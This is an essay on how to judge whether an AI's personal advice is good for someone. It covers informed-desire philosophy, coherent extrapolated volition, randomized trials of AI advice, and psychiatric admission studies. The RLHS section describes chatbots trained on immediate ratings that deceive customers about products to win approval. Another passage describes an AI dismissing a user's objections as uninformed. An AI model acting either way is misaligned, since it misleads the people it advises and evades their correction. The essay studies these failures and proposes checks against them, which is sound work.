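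If she hears from the patients first, she comes to see nursing as her calling. She had rated staying and leaving equally on her own scale, and now she rates staying 4 points higher. When she then hears from the older nurses, she thinks the work is worth the damage, and the lead shrinks by only 2 points. If she hears from the older nurses first, she becomes frightened for her health, and staying falls 3 points behind leaving. When she then hears from the patients, their gratitude sounds to her like pressure to sacrifice herself, and staying regains only 1 point.

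| Order of learning | After the first account | After the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, then older nurses | +4 | +2 | Stay |
| Older nurses, then patients | −3 | −2 | Leave |

Both Mayas end up knowing exactly the same facts. If Maya simply gave too much weight to the account she heard first, better reasoning would correct that. But if hearing it changed what she cares about, she has made no error to correct. Railton recognises this problem. He suggests that one might build up to A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desires, but concedes that this depends on a "big 'if'", that the order makes no difference in the end.

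A defender could consider every order and count a verdict only if nearly all of them lead to it. Ten facts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but a computer model of Maya could try a sample of them. If the orders split evenly, the most natural conclusion is that neither option is better for her. An AI that confidently told her to stay would then be claiming to know something false.

### Why listen to the informed self?

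Even if the informed Maya gives one clear verdict, the real Maya might reasonably ignore it. Rosati argued that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. A blunt person who lacks empathy may not care what her informed self would want for her, because that self would need empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

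Railton's extra step is partly an answer to this. Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* that philosophers moved from what the informed self wants to what she would advise because she is in effect a different person. But her advice may still reflect concerns that the real person lacks. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the blunt person wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser's advice reflects something she already cares about. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still looks strong.

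David Enoch raised a more basic problem in 2005. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to replace the battery. Subjectivists think that a person's desires make things good for her, so it is unclear why they should want to improve those desires first. If informed desires are more accurate, there seems to be some independent fact that they are more accurate about, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

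Sobel answers that the more people know about an option, the more their desire is for the option itself and not for a mistaken idea of it. If Maya wants to retrain because she pictures free evenings, and the new job has none, she wants a job that doesn't exist. Sobel compares this to an ice cream tasting where the organisers have people cleanse their palates so that they taste the ice cream and not their toothpaste. The organisers can do this without any view about which flavour people ought to prefer. Enoch was not persuaded, and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

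Sobel's answer seems right about information, but it doesn't justify every kind of improvement. *On the limits of idealized values* lists other improvements that philosophers have proposed, including more willpower, more empathy and the removal of biases. An accurate picture of accountancy shows Maya what she is choosing, whereas more empathy might change which career she prefers even if she already had an accurate picture of both. Anyone who builds a simulated "informed Maya" has to decide which improvements to include, and could easily pick the ones that produce the advice they already favour.

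### An AI that does what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a hypothetical superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was.

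He also suggested three ways such a prediction can be doubtful. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. Maya would quickly accept that a course takes four years if she saw the prospectus, so a wish based on that fact is close. A wish she would accept only after years of education is much more distant. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when two orders of learning lead to opposite verdicts. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Maya would complain whether she stayed or left.

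Yudkowsky wanted distance and spread to weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that", so a warning that Maya would bitterly regret resigning needs less certainty than a plan for the rest of her career. When a wish is too chaotic to predict, the AI is supposed to stop or ask rather than guess.

The proposal is for humanity as a whole, and the AI would act only where people's informed wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, notes that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. Maya's career is more like pizza toppings, a matter on which people's informed wishes may differ. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses a possible version for one person, but Yudkowsky offered no method for computing anyone's informed wishes and no test of whether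 an AI had got them right.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Training a chatbot on ratings that people give straight after an answer can reward it for raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests a much more modest version of the fully informed standard, in which raters see a simulation of what happens next before they rate the advice.

In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. The researchers scored the result by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

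Suppose a television scores 0.8 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. This one doesn't, but the chatbot implies that it does and leaves the customer 90% sure. The customer then expects a score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, and will probably rate the advice highly. If a separate simulation gives only a 5% chance that the television has 8K, the expected score is 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.91. Misleading the customer can raise the first number but not the second, because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even when the chatbot's own model of the world produces the simulation.

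They used a language model in place of human raters to produce the training data, and tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. A return counted as regret.

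| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that people can initially approve of bad advice, and that learning one more fact can be enough for them to recognize it.

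It is much weaker evidence about advice on how to live. The researchers gave each customer a requirement, so there was a correct answer to check against, and the chatbot only had to be honest about a product. Maya has no such requirements for her life. A simulation of her next ten years would also be far less reliable than a check on a television's resolution. Training on it might stop an AI from flattering her, but the AI would still learn to give bad advice from any mistakes in the simulation. Liang and colleagues say that complex decisions with long-term effects will need more elaborate simulations.

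### When the AI is both judge and source

Suppose the AI tells Maya, "You would agree with me if you knew what I know." If a study scores the AI against its own prediction of what an informed Maya would say, the AI gets 100% however bad its advice is. Scoring against Maya's present approval has the reverse problem, because her own judgments then get 100% by definition. The AI can also dismiss any objection. If Maya reads its reasons and still wants to leave, it can reply that she hasn't fully understood them yet.

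Yudkowsky thought that people should not try to predict a friend's informed wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles the matter between humans, because people are unreliable at such predictions and too fond of running each other's lives. He thought different precautions might suit an AI, and considered a Last Judge, a person who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But he worried about giving people today a veto over the future, since many people in 1800 would have been horrified by changes that most people now welcome. Maya's refusal could likewise block advice that she would have accepted with more knowledge. Requiring her agreement is therefore too strict a test of the AI, but some test is still needed to show when the AI is wrong.

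Researchers could at least check some of these predictions.

**Sealed predictions.** The AI could record its prediction, along with the facts it relies on, before Maya learns anything new. Someone else would verify those facts, add the strongest facts on the other side, and write a neutral summary. Maya would read it without talking to the AI and then decide. Because the prediction is on record, the AI can't say afterwards that she needed to know something else.

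Suppose the AI opposes the plans of 200 people and predicts that all of them would change their minds after reading their summaries. Half of them read the summaries and half read nothing. If 70 of the readers and 15 of the others change their minds, the summaries probably changed about 55 minds.

The researchers should also ask the readers beforehand whether they expect the facts to change their minds. Suppose ten of the 100 readers say yes and all ten are right, while the other 90 say no and 60 of them are wrong. The readers have then predicted 40 of their own verdicts correctly, and the AI has predicted 70. That would be good evidence that the AI can predict what the readers will think after learning those facts better than they can themselves.

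Giving someone a short summary of the facts and asking for their judgment again would leave open what they would think if they knew everything else. A few pages can correct a mistake about the length of a course, but they can't let anyone foresee how each outcome would feel, as Sidgwick's account requires, and one more fact might reverse the verdict again. Randomizing the order of the facts would show how much the order affects the verdict. Railton also warns that giving people the information they need to find their real interests may change those interests, so even a neutral summary could create the preference it is supposed to reveal.

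**Separate AIs.** Researchers could give Maya's file to several other AIs, without the first one's advice, and ask each what an informed Maya would choose. If they disagree, either at least some of them are wrong or the question has no settled answer, so Maya has good reason to distrust a confident prediction. Agreement is less informative, because none of the AIs can observe the informed Maya, and AI models share many of their errors, as Hossain and colleagues found with AI judges. For example, they could all have learned from the same career guides that nurses who leave regret it. This check can catch one AI's peculiar mistakes or its tendency to flatter Maya, but it doesn't test assumptions the models share.

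Sobel traces full-information theories partly to Mill's view that a person must have experienced two pleasures to compare them well. The researchers in Maya's case could look for people who have worked as nurses and in the profession she is considering. These people have the emotional knowledge that a summary lacks, and they are independent of the AI.

People who have lived both lives did so in a particular order, which may have shaped their verdicts. Suppose 70% of those who left nursing for accountancy prefer accountancy, and 70% of those who made the opposite move prefer nursing. Both groups may prefer whatever they did last, or people may tend to leave jobs that never suited them. Either way, asking only the former nurses would have given a misleading answer in favour of accountancy.

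Even a large majority in both groups would show only what suited them. Railton expects people to have similar interests as far as their constitutions and circumstances are alike, so the groups should provide better evidence on matters such as how badly night shifts disrupt sleep than on how much Maya would miss her patients, which may depend on things about her that none of them share.

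## Measured well-being and other outcomes

Researchers can measure how people are doing at a fixed time after a decision instead of asking anyone for a verdict. Former nurses who have tried accountancy can say which life they preferred, but their answer may depend on which job they did last. A measured outcome is a later state of the person, such as life satisfaction, mood, symptoms of depression or survival, that researchers record with the same instrument for everyone. Maya's fall in life satisfaction from 7 to 6 is an example.

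This standard can contradict Maya, every expert and every crowd. Counsellors reward only advice they recognise as good. Suppose an AI gave nurses advice that counsellors thought foolish, and two years later the nurses who followed it were doing better than similar nurses who had ignored it. A researcher who scored outcomes would still give the AI credit. However, someone has to choose what to measure, and can measure it only in the life each person went on to live.

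### What the instruments record

Each instrument suits some theories of a person's good better than others.

| Instrument | What researchers record | Theory behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | The person's judgment of their life as a whole | Global desire and life-satisfaction theories |
| Sampled mood | How the person feels at many separate moments | Hedonism |
| Psychological needs | How capable, free and connected to others the person feels | Usually an objective list |
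| Clinical scales | Symptoms of an illness such as depression | Any theory on which suffering is bad |
| Health and survival | Illness, disability and death | An objective list, or a means to something else |

On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a standard questionnaire from 1985, people rate five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35. It takes a minute to fill in, but the score depends on what people compare their lives with. If Maya's closest friend leaves the ward and thrives, Maya's score may drop although nothing in her own life has changed.

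Researchers sample mood by sending prompts to people's phones at random times and asking how they feel at that moment. A hundred answers over two weeks would give a fair estimate of how Maya felt in that time, without relying on her memory. They would not show whether she thought the bad hours were worth it. A nurse can feel tense for most of a shift and still regard it as the best thing she did all week.

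Clinical scales are limited in a different way, because they are better at detecting harm than at comparing two reasonably good lives. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, covers nine symptoms and gives a total from 0 to 27, and doctors often investigate further at 10 or above. If Maya's score fell from 14 to 5 after she changed jobs, most people would agree that something had improved. But if she had scored 2 before the change, her score could hardly improve, even if she had moved from a tolerable job to one she loved.

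Survival is the easiest outcome to verify, and an AI cannot improve it by flattering people. But most career advice barely affects survival, and a longer life is not always a better one. Health economists often combine length and quality of life by counting a year in full health as 1 and a year with an illness as some fraction, such as 0.7. Those fractions usually come from surveys about which states of health people prefer, so the combined measure still depends on people's attitudes.

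### What validation leaves open

Psychologists validate well-being questionnaires with the same kinds of checks they use for personality tests. Scores should be stable over a few weeks, match friends' impressions of how happy someone is, and fall after events such as losing a job.

In 2016, Anna Alexandrova and the philosopher Daniel Haybron argued that this procedure, as psychologists practise it, does not secure valid measures of well-being. They did not object to the logic of checking how well the scores fit everything else people know about the subject, but they complained that researchers look carefully at correlations and mostly ignore philosophical arguments about what well-being is.

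Different things can produce the same correlations. People who are cheerful, who are content with little, or whose lives are going well may all give steady answers, seem happy to their friends and suffer when they lose their jobs. A questionnaire that measured cheerfulness instead of well-being could therefore pass all these checks. Suppose Maya rates her life 8 out of 10 because she was brought up to think that complaining is ungrateful. Her answer might be stable and match her friends' opinion of her, but whether it shows that her life is going well depends on whether being satisfied for that reason is good for her. Further correlations can't settle whether it is good for her.

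Physicists also began with crude thermometers and improved the instruments and the theory together, which is a fair defence of using well-being scales. This defence is compatible with Alexandrova and Haybron's criticism, since the physicists did work on the theory. In the meantime, a trial with a validated scale can support the claim that if life satisfaction is a good guide to these people's good, then the advice that raised it was good for them.

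### A trial of AI advice

The largest trial of how AI advice affects people comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Its researchers worked with a colleague from Limbic AI, a health technology company. The original version of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,302 British adults who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the AI's advice.

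The researchers released a much larger version, with 6,474 people and two more models, on 26 August 2026, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% |
| Followed advice from a chat about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
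| Would have seen a potentially harmful reply without the safety filter | 0.96% | 1.13% |

The main result held in the larger trial. With all three models, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off two to three weeks later than people who had talked about hobbies. The reports differ slightly on the first few minutes. The 2025 abstract reports that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being. In the larger trial, well-being rose briefly after both kinds of conversation, but *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia, notes that it stayed lower among those who had discussed a problem. Both can be true if the reduction in the 2025 abstract is relative to the hobby group.

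In the August version, more than 65% of people acted on advice that the researchers' software classified as high-stakes. People were least likely to follow the AI's advice on careers, where 61.4% did so. All these figures are self-reported, and "following" advice can mean anything from booking a doctor's appointment to leaving a husband.

People who said they had followed the advice reported a rise in well-being, but so did people who had followed advice about their hobbies. The rise therefore does not prove that the advice worked. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who already felt better may have had more energy to act.

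The lack of a measured gain also does not prove that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to an AI, so neither group could be compared with people who had no conversation. Two or three weeks is also a short time to feel the benefit of a career change. And the AI may often have recommended what people already intended to do. Suppose 80% of participants already intended to do what the AI recommended, and the other 20% each gained 0.2 standard deviations by following its advice. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around the average.) The average gain across all participants would be only 0.04 standard deviations, which even a trial of this size could easily miss.

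The trial's main limitation for judging who knows better is its choice of comparison. The researchers assigned some people to discuss a problem and others to discuss a hobby, but they assigned no one to follow their own plan where it conflicted with the AI's recommendation. The trial could have shown a large benefit even if the AI knew less than the participants about their good, since talking a problem through may help people carry out a plan they already had. It could also have shown no benefit if the AI was right in every dispute but disputes were rare.

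In the 2025 version, Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI could see a participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. People whose AI had this information were more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%) and later reported higher well-being. This is some evidence that knowing about a person makes an AI's advice more useful to them. But the information may only have made the advice more convincing or made people feel listened to, and the trial still did not compare the AI's judgment with the participants' own.

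### Levitt's coin

An adviser with no information about anyone can also do rather well. In 2013, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who were struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", and the site flipped a simulated coin to tell them either to make the change or to keep things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. About 30% of them had nominated a friend or relative to confirm what they did, and he surveyed those people too.

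Levitt's working paper *Heads or Tails* (2016) analyses 22,511 coin tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job. After two months, 63% of respondents had followed the toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone who got heads, the instruction to change, was about 25 percentage points more likely to have changed than someone who got tails. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, 56% had followed the toss, a gap of about 12 points.

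Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those who had made an important change were about one point happier than those who had not, but that comparison proves little, because the two groups also differed in age, income and much else. The coin gets around this. Heads and tails fell at random, so the two groups were alike on average before the toss, and any later difference in happiness must come from the toss. Levitt divided that difference by the difference in how many people made the change:

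effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose 52% of people who get heads quit their jobs, compared with 40% of those who get tails, and the heads group ends up 0.12 points happier on average. Dividing the 0.12-point difference in happiness by the 0.12 difference in quitting rates gives an average effect of one point for people whose decision the coin changed. This calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision, which would be false if, for instance, people felt guilty about disobeying the coin.

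Across all the decisions Levitt analysed this way, making the change raised happiness by about 0.48 points after six months. The whole gain came from important decisions, where he estimates a very large effect of roughly one standard deviation. Less important ones, such as whether to dye one's hair, made no measurable difference. Even important changes produced no clear gain after two months, so a study that stopped then would have missed the main result. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), adds that people assigned by the coin toss to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decision, so the result for later endorsement matched the result for happiness.

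The participants were not typical. Most had come through media connected with *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also torn about their decision and willing to let a coin influence it. Levitt considers whether they were people who had put off obvious changes for too long. He replies that such people should have felt better within two months, and the participants did not. That reply seems weak, since a new job can take longer than two months to make someone happier.

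Some people also never answered the surveys. Levitt found from the friends' reports that about 86% of those who had followed the coin toss completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who had not. The true share of people who followed the toss was therefore probably lower than the share in the surveys, though he sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the effect on happiness.

If people judged their own good perfectly, those who were torn should have done about equally well either way. They did better when the coin came up heads, which meant making the change, so on average they had been too cautious. An adviser who knew nothing about them could have improved their lives on average by always recommending the change.

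Suppose that an important change would raise happiness by one point for 60 out of 100 torn people and lower it by one point for the other 40. If everyone changes, the average gain is 0.2 points. An AI that could distinguish the two groups would advise only the 60 to change, for an average gain of 0.6. If a trial finds that people who follow an AI gain 0.2, the AI may have learned only that torn people are too hesitant, so its advice must also do better than telling everyone to change. Maya's AI told her to stay, although Levitt's result favors quitting. To be right about her, it would need information that distinguishes her from the job quitters he studied.

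### Surveys of AI users and an experiment in giving AI up

Without random assignment, even an average effect is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of Claude users, found that well-being tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again six months later. The survey covered life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

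People who used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use scored higher on all four measures. The strongest correlation, with self-knowledge, was 0.36, so deliberate use accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Deliberate use might help people understand themselves, people who understand themselves might find it easier to use AI deliberately, or a calm period in life might help with both.

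A missing correlation is just as hard to interpret. The amount of use had no clear link with well-being, but AI could still have affected it. Suppose half of all users are struggling and would rate their lives at 6 without AI, while the rest are at 7. The struggling half use AI heavily, and it lifts them to 7. Heavy and light users then have the same average, so a researcher finds no correlation, although AI has raised well-being by one point for half of all users. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, makes this mistake when it treats a similar finding about capability as proof that use did not cause the decline.

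Participants' average sense of capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale over the six months. Every participant used Claude, so the study could not test whether non-users would have lost confidence too.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead used random assignment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness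 was 0.16 standard deviations.

The experiment found no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological well-being, but it was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 and could have missed smaller ones. The loneliness result also calls for some caution because only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, and about a fifth of the two-week group had broken the rules. Adjusting statistically for the dropouts gave similar results.

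Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence about cause and effect than the Claude survey, at least for people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. But it tests the effect of having an AI assistant at all, not the quality of the assistant's advice. Someone could be lonelier because they ask a chatbot instead of a friend, even if the chatbot's advice is better than both the friend's advice and the person's own judgment.

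### A trial of who knows better

The randomised trial suggested for later endorsement could use measured outcomes instead. Researchers would again record each person's plan and the AI's recommendation, keep only the cases where they conflict, and encourage one option at random. Some further steps would make the result easier to trust:

1. Someone outside the research team decides which recommendations conflict with people's plans.
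2. A coach who does not know which option came from the AI presents the reasons for the encouraged one, with equal time and warmth in both groups.
3. On dates fixed in advance, the researchers measure life satisfaction, mood and health in both groups.
4. They compare the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the encouragement.

The last step matters because people who comply may differ from people who don't. If the researchers compared only those who complied, they would lose the benefit of random assignment, as Levitt would have if he had compared people who changed with people who didn't.

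Unlike a count of disputes won, an outcome scale also reflects how much is at stake in each dispute. A disastrous recommendation about a marriage would lower the AI group's average far more than a poor tip about evening classes.

Such a trial would have to be large. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. When d is 0.1, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. If life-satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of 0.1 is a difference of 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

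That assumes everyone does what the researchers encourage. If encouragement changes what only half of them do, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.05, and the trial needs four times as many people, or about 6,300 per group. If an AI and the people it advises disagreed on 38% of decisions, as in the earlier example, researchers would have to recruit about 33,000 people to find the 12,600 disagreements needed for both groups. Levitt's coin toss changed what about 12% of people did when the decision was important. With encouragement that weak, each group would need roughly 109,000 people. Levitt needed far fewer because the effect he found was about ten times as large.

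Researchers can save some of this effort by also measuring life satisfaction before the trial. If the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required sample size by a quarter.

A clear result in the AI's favor would be much stronger evidence than any existing study provides. It would show that, among people whom encouragement can sway, following the AI's recommendation when it conflicted with their own plan led to a better measured outcome on average than following the plan. To test whether this advantage depended on tailoring the advice to each person, the researchers could encourage another group to follow recommendations that the AI wrote for other people of similar age and occupation. If that group did just as well, the advantage would come from general knowledge about people.

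A loss would be harder to interpret. People may do worse in a job because someone steered them into it, as Bullock's argument about personal sovereignty suggests, so the AI could lose even if it was right about which job suited them. In that case, the trial would be a sound test of whether to follow the AI's advice but a misleading test of what the AI knew.

### Averages and one person's life

Even a perfect trial would not show whether the AI was right about Maya, because random assignment lets us estimate only how the other option would have turned out on average for a group.

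Suppose people who followed the AI's advice end up 0.2 points more satisfied, on average, than a comparison group. The advice could have raised everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 points, or it could have raised it by half a point for 70% of them and lowered it by half a point for the other 30% (0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2). If scores were more spread out in the AI group than in the comparison group, researchers would have reason to suspect that the advice affected people differently, but they still could not identify the people it had harmed.

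Researchers could look at narrower groups, such as nurses in their thirties with some savings. The average for such a group would reflect Maya's situation better, but a trial with just enough people for one overall comparison would have far too few of these nurses for a separate one. Maya could still reasonably give weight to the overall average, much as a patient takes a drug because it helped most people in a trial, without knowing whether it will help her.

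When a choice is small and reversible, researchers can better estimate its effect on an individual. Doctors sometimes give one patient a drug and a placebo in alternating periods and compare how the patient feels in each. If an AI told Maya to go to bed an hour earlier, she could try it every other week for three months and see whether her mood was better in those weeks. She can't alternate between careers like this. If she left nursing for four years and then came back, she would be older, have less money and know what the other job was like, so her return to the ward would not show how those four years would have gone had she stayed.

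## When the standards disagree about the same decision

Maya's counsellors, her own later verdict and her questionnaire answers led to different scores for the same advice. Maya is hypothetical, but the standards also conflict over real decisions, such as whether to admit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. In *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital, so most of these decisions lacked the patient's present approval. Later endorsement favours admission, since after three months 63% of patients in the European study said theirs had been right. Expert judgment favours it too, at least around Pittsburgh, where emergency doctors admit 78% of the people they evaluate. But when researchers there measured outcomes, they found that admission roughly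 doubled the risk of suicide or overdose among patients whom some doctors would admit and others would not.

### Which doctor happens to be free

Comparing admitted patients with released ones proves little about the effect of admission, because doctors tend to admit the people who seem most at risk. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish cohort study, reports that most earlier research found a higher risk of suicide after involuntary care, but a few studies found a lower risk or no link. Researchers can't admit people at random to find out, because that would be unethical.

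*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses records of emergency psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone there seems dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness, an emergency doctor has two hours to evaluate them and can order a stay of up to five days. A doctor who finishes one case takes the most urgent patient on the list, so patients are assigned to doctors almost at random. Doctors near the bottom of the range of admission rates admitted 64% of the people they saw, while those near the top admitted 93%.

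Among people who arrived at the same hospital on similar shifts, getting a doctor whose admission rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a patient's chance of admission by about 8.3 points and their chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by about 0.08 points. Dividing 0.08 by 8.3, the same calculation as for Levitt's coin, gives roughly one extra death for every 100 people whose admission depended on the doctor.

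Judgment-call cases are people whom some doctors would admit and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that they made up 43% of the 16,630 evaluations. If doctors had released them all, an estimated 1.1% would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Admission raised that share by 1.0 percentage point, to 2.1%. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true increase in deaths could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.8 points.

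The results don't show how admission affects people whom every doctor would admit, since their admission didn't depend on which doctor they happened to see. The study's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns against concluding that all involuntary admissions do more harm than good. The study also covered only adults under 65 on their first evaluation, partly because hospitals sometimes send returning patients to a doctor who knows them.

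The writer Freddie deBoer criticized the design in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, questioning among other things how random the assignment was. Pim Welle replied in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report* that the claim of random assignment applies only to first evaluations within a given shift. The data support Welle, since patients' recorded characteristics helped predict whether they would be admitted but not whether they would get a doctor who admits readily. Welle also mentions that deBoer credits a hospital stay with saving his life, and accepts that some people will always benefit, which is compatible with an average increase in deaths.

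Admission may do harm by disrupting people's lives. Earnings fell by about $1,100 in the quarter after admission, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter ended up in one, with no clear increase in outpatient care. Death and lost earnings directly harm the patient. The violent-crime figure mainly measures danger to other people, although being prosecuted also harms the patient.

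It is also unclear whether doctors who admit someone are judging what is good for that person. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab argues in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* that many admissions protect doctors from blame, because a doctor can be sued over a patient who dies after release but not over one who loses a job and home after admission. Experience doesn't seem to make doctors agree more, either. Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, gave written cases to 246 psychiatrists and trainees and found that years of experience did not predict how readily they would admit a patient.

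### How both findings can be true

The finding that 63% of patients endorsed their admission does not strictly contradict the finding of extra deaths in Pennsylvania, because the two come from different countries, laws and decades. Half of the European patients were still in hospital after a month, whereas about 63% of the Pennsylvania admissions did not extend beyond five days. The Pennsylvania researchers say that effects almost certainly vary between programmes, in a reply to a reader of the study's summary on Liberty Street Economics, *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025).

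The two studies also describe different patients. The European figure covers everyone who was admitted and answered the question, including people whom any doctor would have admitted. Suppose 60 out of 100 admitted patients are clear cases, and 54 of them later endorse their admission. The other 40 are judgment calls, and only 9 of them endorse it. The overall figure is then 63%, although fewer than a quarter of the judgment-call patients endorse their admission.

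Surveys leave out patients who die, but counting them would barely change the share who endorse their admission. If doctors admit 1,000 patients for whom admission is a judgment call, about 21 will die by suicide or overdose within three months, compared with 11 if they were not admitted. Suppose 63% of the 979 survivors call their admission right. Counting all 21 deaths as "wrong" would lower the figure only to about 62%. The figure would therefore hardly reflect an increase in deaths large enough to make most people reject a treatment. Losing touch with unhappy survivors could distort it much more.

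The standards could disagree even about the same patient. If being admitted to hospital raises her risk of death from 1.1% to 2.1%, she will probably still survive. She may be sincerely grateful that the hospital took her in, since she has no way to know that she would have been safer at home. Her gratitude is good evidence of how she sees the admission, but very poor evidence of whether it raised her risk of death by one percentage point.

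Nobody has yet applied both standards to the same group. Welle would like to survey a representative sample of former patients. If the survey included released patients, researchers could again use the chance assignment of patients to doctors, this time to compare how many people endorse each decision. A majority might endorse admission even in judgment-call cases, which would be a real conflict with the death figures.

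### A longer procedure that people remember as less unpleasant

How an experience feels at the time can also conflict with how the person remembers it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, studied 682 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but less painful than what came before.

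Patients rated their pain every minute on a scale of 0 to 10. Over the last three minutes, pain averaged 1.7 for patients with the longer ending and 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, patients with the longer ending rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others, and fewer of them ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of a list of unpleasant experiences (8% against 14%).

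Extra minutes of mild pain can only add to a patient's total pain, so a hedonist who adds up moments should prefer the shorter procedure, while patients remember the longer one more favourably. We infer this conflict from the study's design rather than from the measured totals. The longer procedure lasted on average less than a minute more than the standard one, and neither duration nor average pain differed significantly between the two.

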